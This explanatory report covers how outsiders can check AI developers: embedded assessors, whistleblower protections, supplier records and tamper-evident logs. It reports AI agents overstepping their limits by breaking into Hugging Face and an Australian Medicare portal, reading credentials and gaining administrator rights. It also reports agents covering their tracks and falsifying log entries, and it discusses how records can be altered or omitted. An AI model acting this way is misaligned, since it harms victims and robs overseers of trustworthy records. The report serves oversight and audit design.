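| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, tests and results; about eight more weeks intended for early 2027 | No public results about internal-only models |
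| OpenAI and Goodfire | Training runs, debugging and alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

At Anthropic, METR can look into risks, incidents and practices generally. At OpenAI, it examines only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. The largest run is a sensible place to start because it probably produces OpenAI's most capable model, but METR won't see misbehaviour that occurred only in smaller runs. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

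Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement, Apollo can't publish what it hears in conversation on the speaker's word alone. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that staff turned off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently, for instance from the monitoring records, or gets a company attestation, a formal written statement by OpenAI that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

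The rule has some advantages. Engineers can be wrong, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. Readers would also learn something from a refusal, especially if Apollo could tell them roughly what it had asked OpenAI to confirm. But OpenAI could prevent Apollo from publishing an inconvenient fact by refusing to confirm it and withholding the records that would prove it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

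### Employee-level access

Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI also approves research team members in many cases, according to Mother Jones.

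The restriction on unplanned conversations is probably the most damaging, because employees can point out problems that an assessor hasn't thought to ask about. An employee who has to go through the company first may well not bother, particularly as OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over how they shared information with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

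OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can use the attestation process to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of what they can access, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

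This is a fair defence of the agreements as pilots, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms were so much narrower than those Anthropic had given METR a month earlier, when there were no standards either. thezvi welcomes the four projects but thinks they fall well short of the pledge. OpenAI linked its announcement to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which may mean it now measures itself against the weaker commitment.

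Anthropic doesn't give METR quite the same access as an employee either. It withholds model architecture because METR may also work for its competitors, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share the details after an internal review when they really matter. An assessor can judge many questions about a model's behaviour without knowing its architecture, but would need at least some of those details to check a claim that a new design makes the model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence.

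### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence such agreements should give the public. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if the developer were deceptive.

At the first level, assessors spend a limited time on a system. They need access to the model and some private information about it, but they accept much of what the developer supplies without checking it. At the second, they also examine the company's practices, so they need internal documents and conversations with staff. At the third, they need deeper access over a longer period so that they can test the developer's evidence themselves. At the fourth, they need continuous access and ways to verify that the records are genuine and complete. The paper treats the first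 level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

On this scale, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look like first-level work. METR's team at Anthropic may reach the second level because it can examine practices and speak freely to staff. Neither company has agreed to anything close to the fourth level. The Hugging Face investigation also fell short of that level because it relied on OpenAI's own records.

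A higher level isn't always worth the trouble. A buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot gives accurate tax advice needs only the first. Governments that rely on each other's developers to stop training at an agreed limit would want the fourth, because each would expect the others to cheat if they could.

### Choosing and paying the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and Anthropic pays one of them. Anthropic's first choice, announced on the same day as the open letter, was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can assess other developers too.

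Accenture and Anthropic had already announced a partnership in December 2025, and they run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes. Faculty therefore appears to fail the letter's condition about other significant commercial business. Accenture is very large and hardly depends on Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report on Claude could still hurt a business in which Accenture has a stake. Under Anthropic's criteria, published in October, an assessor should not hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria don't specify how much shared business is too much.

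METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages $200 million a year. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An assessor that takes no money from a developer can also depend on it for access. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

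The best evidence on the effect of payment comes from pollution inspections in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

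Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at about a fifth of the plants, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants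 also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, and the worst polluters cut the most.

The trial shows how badly auditing can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its auditor, even if the auditor has a clear standard and a simple instrument. AI assessors have neither, so a biased one would be harder to catch. If an engineer repeats an auditor's dust measurement and gets a reading five times higher, there is reason to suspect the auditor. But two honest assessors could read the same 1,000 transcripts and disagree about whether a model was deceptive or confused.

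There are also reasons to expect less bias in AI assessments. The Gujarat auditors competed for many small contracts, and their individual reports got little public attention. A well-known nonprofit that wrongly cleared a model could lose its reputation after one serious incident.

Repeat checks seem to carry over best. If someone rechecks a random fifth of an auditor's readings, an auditor who fakes ten of them has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of the ten is rechecked. A second assessor could repeat a random fifth of the first assessor's searches on the same transcripts, without knowing the earlier results. The developer would need to keep the transcripts and give both assessors access, but it would not have to publish anything new.

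Randomly assigning assessors to developers would be harder, because few organisations can assess the most advanced models and a developer has good reason to want a say in who sees its training data. A public body could draw at random from a list of approved assessors and let developers object for stated reasons, such as an assessor's current work for a competitor.

Changing how assessors are funded is currently the reform with the most support. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic itself thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". But the researchers in Gujarat introduced pooled funding together with random assignment and repeat checks, so their results can't show how much pooled funding would achieve if developers still chose their assessors.

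## Employees, victims and suppliers as independent sources

Even an assessor working inside a developer sees mostly what the access agreement allows. Employees, organisations that a model has broken into, and suppliers of chips and electricity have evidence that the developer did not select. This evidence is especially useful for finding omissions. For example, an engineer who knows of a seventh incident can show that a developer's published list of six is incomplete, even if all six entries are accurate.

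### How employees can report a concern

An employee who knows of a missing incident can report it inside the company, tell a regulator, testify to a legislature or go to the press. An internal report may get the problem fixed quickly, but outsiders don't hear about it. A regulator may be able to demand the records behind a report, and a legislature can make the matter public. Going to the press reaches the widest audience but usually carries the least legal protection. David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's safety systems team, quit in September 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

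Employees who speak up can lose money as well as their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

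Many employees also don't know what they may report. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

### What California's SB 53 protects

Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 to a government agency, and California's general whistleblower law forbids employers from retaliating. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the example of an employee who tells the authorities that the company has made misleading statements about its safety framework.

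SB 53 adds protection for reporting dangers that break no law, but only for a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text reproduced by FindLaw (2026), the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Under the definitions in FindLaw's copy, the incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

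The institute thinks "covered employee" in SB 53 could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The law generally doesn't cover contractors, even though developers often hire them to test models. It doesn't cover outside assessors either, so a METR employee who found a danger inside OpenAI would have no protection under it.

Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. "Federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and the law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

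SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can temporarily block a punishment and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat.

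Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. What an officer or director receives each quarter does not include reports that accuse them. But the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, which may be easy if only a dozen people knew about the problem.

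### The late amendments

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to a California State Assembly analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that amendments weakened the bill on 29 August 2025 and again by 5 September, after discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. A later Assembly analysis warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

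Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower protection, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. He also said developers' worries about trade secrets deserved weight. These concerns are a stronger reason to limit what people can disclose and to whom than to exclude contractors, since reports under the law already go to officials and managers rather than newspapers.

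Covered employees can report any catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, including the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. The newspaper therefore overstates the law's limits when it says that, apart from predictions of a rogue AI catastrophe, employees are protected only after harm has occurred. It relies on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mainly determines who counts as a covered employee. The threshold of 50 people deserves more criticism, because an employee can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of failure would injure.

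### Federal and European protection

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), Democrats won both chambers in the elections, and the new Congress takes office in January. If the bill hasn't passed by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

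In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act anonymously. The Act brought such reports under the EU's whistleblower directive from 2 August 2026. The directive also protects contractors and whistleblowers' relatives, which would matter in San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But a researcher there who used the tool could probably not rely on European law in a dispute with a Californian employer. California's SB 53 protects employees who report to certain recipients, and it does not list foreign regulators among them.

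### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who wanted the company's models to remain open to monitoring. A month earlier, The Information had reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI had begun looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

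OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, it said that its investigation had found more than the researchers had described in public. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

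Two of the researchers link their dismissals to their contact with outside assessors. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He says a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he removed company secrets first.

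Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI could regard an unapproved conversation with an assessor as mishandling information. The key questions are what the researchers said and whether they had permission. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the disappearing messages may have contained the best evidence for either side. Korbak fairly calls such messages a basic security practice, but they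 also left him with less evidence for his defence.

SB 53 would only partly help the researchers. It doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt, but it can protect warnings to managers if the employee reasonably believes that they concern a catastrophic risk. Balesni had also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. If he could show that a protected warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

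The dismissals may make assessors' work harder, whichever side is right. Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC (2026). Korbak wants clear rules on how staff can talk to assessors. OpenAI's November agreements with assessors set some, but all three researchers objected that the arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to, as thezvi reports.

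### The Medicare portal

An organisation that a model breaks into has its own server logs, which the developer does not control. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. But a victim that does not notice a break-in has no reason to check its logs, as apparently happened in Australia.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures, and on 18 June it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It ran commands there, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached patients'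 records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, by emailing a publicly listed address. Later that month Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public at the United Nations.

An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling the affected organisations. Asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response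 to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. These figures come from OpenAI's search of its own records, and other victims may not know they were affected.

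Kwon said OpenAI would now notify organisations immediately, even if it had only partial information, and was reviewing tests back to November 2025. It had reported another intrusion, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting, which the government was considering. Anthropic told the committee it had found no similar cases in Australia, but it too had searched only its own files.

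The security firm Asymmetric Security reported on 1 October that OpenAI agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Government agencies can now compare OpenAI's account with their own logs. A mismatch would be informative, but a match would be weaker evidence if the agents had altered the logs. Copies kept on a separate system that an intruder could not reach would be much better evidence.

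### Chips, electricity and satellite images

Suppliers can help outsiders estimate how much computing power a developer has. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents because it bills for them. Chip makers report their sales, though usually without a full list of buyers. Applications for power connections, generators and building work are often public, and satellites can photograph the buildings.

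Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combines satellite images, permits and company statements in its *Frontier Data Centers* database. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so large data centres need cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch's researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. From this they estimate the site's power capacity and, with information about the chips, its computing power. Newer images show which buildings are finished.

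In late 2025, Epoch estimated that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would need about one gigawatt when complete, roughly as much as Seattle. Suppose that each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. The site could then run

1,000,000 kW / 2.5 kW = 400,000 chips

If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, the site does 4 × 10²⁰. At that rate, it would take about 250,000 seconds, or three days, to reach 10²⁶, the amount of training computation above which SB 53 applies to a developer. If the power estimate were 30% too high, it would take about four days. A rough estimate of power is enough to show that the developer could train a model above that threshold.

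Evidence that a developer has chips and a data centre can't show that it used them to train a model. The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or search old transcripts, and the building looks the same from above. A power company might recognise a large training run, because thousands of chips pause and resume together and make demand fluctuate, but it would not know what the model was learning. Two models can also use the same amount of electricity in training and behave very differently, because their behaviour depends on the training data and on what the developer rewarded.

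Supplier records can help check some of a developer's claims. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for misalignment incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips. That is about $3 per chip per hour, a plausible rental price. If OpenAI rents the chips, the supplier's bills could confirm that they exist, but only someone with the transcripts could tell whether the review would catch another Medicare case.

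### Comparing independent sources

When two sources compile lists of incidents separately, outsiders can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Suppose a developer lists 40 organisations that its agents broke into. A government cybersecurity agency, without seeing the list, asks organisations to search their logs and finds ten break-ins by the same developer's agents, four of which are on the list. The six others prove that the list is incomplete. If the developer was equally likely to list any break-in, whether or not the agency found it, the list contains about four-tenths of them all:

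estimated total = 40 × 10 / 4 = 100

Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to count animals. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the developer's true share runs from about 12% to 74%, which puts the total between 54 and about 330. The estimate will also be too low if conspicuous break-ins are more likely to appear on both lists, as they probably are. The method also requires the agency to find its cases without the developer's help. A victim that searches its logs only after the developer emails it, as in the Medicare case, can check the details but can't help outsiders estimate how many other cases there are.

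News reports are often less independent than they look. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* both drew on the Journal's investigation, so a reader of all three articles still had only one newspaper's reporting on the phone searches.

Leaks can be incomplete, because an employee may know only one team's work, and they can be wrong. Jakub Pachocki called The Information's report on Astra "confused", though his company's hunt for a leaker suggests it believed at least some of the report came from inside. People who leak may have shares, a grievance or a new job with a competitor. A victim may want compensation, and a developer accused of retaliation has reasons to describe a dismissal as a security matter. Outsiders can reduce these problems by asking a source for details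 that someone else can check, such as the date of a run, the model's name and the system it reached. An assessor can then ask the developer for a specific transcript, and a victim knows which day's logs to search.

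## Records that outsiders can check for tampering and omission

An assessor who obtains the right transcript still needs to know whether anyone edited it after the run. The developer can let the assessor check this without showing its logs to the public. When it stores a record, it publishes a hash commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from the record with a formula called a hash function. An assessor who later receives the record repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published fingerprint. If the developer has changed even a comma, the two won't match. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint for a record of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the record from the fingerprint, or to make a different record with the same fingerprint.

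An outsider could still guess a very short entry from its hash. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and giving that number only to people who may see the entry.

### Changing one entry in a hash chain

A developer adds entries to its logs all the time, so outsiders need to check the order and number of entries as well as their contents. A hash chain covers all of these by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

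h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. SHA-256 is too laborious to do by hand, so suppose that H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds 101 times the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The log records how often an agent tried to get past a network block in each of three runs: 4, 19 and 7 times. Starting from h(0) = 0, the calculation is

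h(1): 37 × 0 + 101 × 4 = 404, which gives 404

h(2): 37 × 404 + 101 × 19 = 16,867, which gives 867

h(3): 37 × 867 + 101 × 7 = 32,786, which gives 786

The developer publishes the last fingerprint, 786. A month later, it changes the 19 to a 2.

| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Changed record | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 404 | 4 | 404 |
| 2 | 19 | 867 | 2 | 150 |
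| 3 | 7 | 786 | 7 | 257 |

If the developer changes only the record, an assessor who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 150 where the log has 867. The developer can cover this up by replacing 867 and 786 with 150 and 257. The log is then consistent again, but it ends in 257, and the developer has already published 786. (Anyone could cheat this toy formula, for instance by replacing 19 with 1,019, which leaves the last three digits the same. SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.)

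The chain is therefore of little use unless somebody else has a copy of the last fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, warns that a person with enough privileges can rewrite the whole chain undetected if no outside copy exists. The developer also has to publish the fingerprint before it has a reason to tamper with the records. If OpenAI had first published fingerprints of its July transcripts in August, outsiders could have used them only to check for changes made after that.

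The technique is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) recounts that Haber and Stornetta introduced linked hashes to timestamp documents, and that Schneier and Kelsey adapted hashing to protect logs on computers that an attacker might take over. Their method prevents the attacker from secretly altering entries made before the break-in. This protection is relevant to AI developers because OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the computers that stored their message board.

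### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

An assessor checking one old entry against the end of a chain has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes every record, hashes the resulting fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint, the root, is left. With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, this takes 20 rounds of pairing.

The developer publishes the root. To prove that a particular transcript was in the log, it gives the assessor the transcript and the 20 fingerprints it was combined with on the way up the tree. The assessor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the published root. The 20 fingerprints total only 640 bytes, and the assessor learns nothing about the other million records.

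Certificate Transparency applies this method to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a hacked authority might give a criminal one for a bank's address. Authorities therefore enter their certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, where the bank can look for any it never requested. A log's operator can also prove that today's version contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates, and cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

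Certificate Transparency deals with missing entries as well as altered ones. Major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so a criminal gains little from an unlogged one. But an AI agent's break-in works just as well if nobody logs it. Victims also can't search a developer's private log for their own names, the way banks can search certificate logs.

### Random inspection

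Once a developer has committed to a whole log, an assessor can check a random sample of it. If a share f of the records is bad, the probability that n random draws include at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f = 1% of the records are bad and an assessor draws n = 300 at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For other values of f, a 95% chance takes about 3/f draws. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 draws work about as well for ten million records as for ten thousand. The formula assumes that the assessor will recognise a bad record on reading it.

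It also assumes that the developer doesn't choose the pool. If a developer removes the 100 bad transcripts from a set of 10,000 before the draw, the sample will be clean however large it is. The developer should publish the root and the number of entries before the two sides pick the sample, and they should pick it using numbers that neither could have predicted, such as the next day's lottery results. The developer must not get a second try. When 1% of the records are bad, a sample of 300 still comes out clean about 5% of the time, so a developer that could secretly repeat the draw 20 times would have a 63% chance of at least one clean sample.

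Random inspection is nearly useless for finding very rare events. If one record in a million is bad, 300 random draws have a 0.03% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about three million draws. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, it found four break-ins. If each was in a single transcript, someone reading transcripts at random, without repeats, would have to read about 254 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Assessors can use random samples to check routine matters, such as whether staff reviewed the changes they were supposed to, but they need targeted searches to find incidents.

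### Missing and false entries

A hash commitment lets outsiders detect changes only to records that were entered in the log. Every hash will still match if the developer never logged a run, logged something false, or kept embarrassing records in a second log.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with a coding agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and records what happens. They had the harness protect its record with a hash chain, then made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A hash chain would also have preserved the entries that OpenAI's agents falsified.

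Records can also be incomplete without anyone meaning to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran a popular harness, SWE-agent, unmodified, and its records lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model issued several tool calls at once, for example, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection, yet the records looked orderly. The researchers also had an AI model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Developers of logging tools sometimes acknowledge that their records may be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal.

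*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures and hash chains can't reveal an action that was never logged. If a person approved every email that an agent sent, the agent's log would be identical to one from a month in which the agent sent an additional email without approval and left it out. No method that relies on the log alone can tell which happened. In one of the paper's invented examples, an agent's log passes every check and lists three outside emails with attachments, but the company's mail server shows four.

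If outsiders find one incident that a developer did not disclose, they have disproved its claim to have disclosed them all. To support the claim, they need a separate record that the developer does not control and that would have shown any incident it left out.

Dai and colleagues built a separate record of this kind for their coding agents. It logged all traffic between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started, and the files it changed. The researchers compared it with the harness's own record, looking for material that appeared in only one of them. In a test whose rules they fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented material raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The company that supplied the model had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched too. AI and human readers did much worse with only the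 harness's record. A majority vote of three human readers spotted 37% of the alterations in an earlier set.

An AI developer that runs its own model internally may supply the model, write the harness and keep the separate record. One company then holds all three copies. The assessors at OpenAI faced this problem when they traced messages on the agents' board to transcripts, because both records came from OpenAI.

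### Making omissions harder

One remedy is to use hardware to record computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would issue receipts for what AI chips process and how. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests sealed devices on the network connections of AI servers, which would record random samples of the traffic. A developer could not leave a run out of the record simply by switching off a logging program. But the developer and outsiders would both have to trust the new hardware.

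*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing devices at the edge of a cluster to hash everything that enters or leaves, without changing the chips. Outsiders would get only the hashes. A separate cluster that they trust could later rerun the declared work and check that the inputs and outputs match the hashes. According to the paper, this would make it harder to get the results of secret computation out of the cluster but would not directly prevent the computation itself. A developer could also hide messages in users' prompts.

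A simpler option is to store fingerprints or copies of the records with a third party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if a log stays within its operator's own systems, people still have to trust the operator. A third party that holds a file's fingerprint can prove that the file has changed, but can't restore it if the developer deletes it. To do that, the third party would need a copy of the file. The developer could encrypt the copy, as long as someone else also has the key.

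Retention duties would stop developers from deleting records before anyone knows to ask for them. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require the first group of high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Privacy is an obstacle to long retention. *aiAuthZ* describes a system in which the operator can erase the contents of old entries but keep their fingerprints, so the chain can still be checked. An assessor would then know that an entry had existed and what the system had decided, but not what the agent had said. Anthropic found a January break-in only in August, so a developer that erased its transcripts after six months might have had no evidence of it left.

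Outsiders can also compare a developer's logs with billing, network and power records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate how much computation each customer used:

computation = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

The provider would then compare the logged total with the hours it billed. If a developer rented 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, but logged only 600,000, it would have to explain the other 120,000.

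The computation declared for a training run may differ from the amount performed for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ operations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. An assessor who ignored the repetition would wrongly conclude that a third of the work was secret, but accepting this explanation without checking it would let a dishonest developer hide the same amount.

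Power readings have a similar weakness. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that compares a chip's electrical current with the patterns of its declared work. The monitor worked when it had reference patterns for every kind of declared work, but it could not tell hidden training from undeclared non-AI work. Bills and power readings are better for detecting a large secret training run than for detecting a break-in, because an agent may use no more electricity breaking into a website than booking a flight.

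### Testing a model without seeing it

A developer doesn't want an assessor to copy its weights, and an assessor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, since the developer could train the model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the usual arrangements protect mainly the developer. Assessors send their questions through the developer's service and can't verify a promise not to log them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and reduced pollution only during those tests. A developer wouldn't need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is under way.

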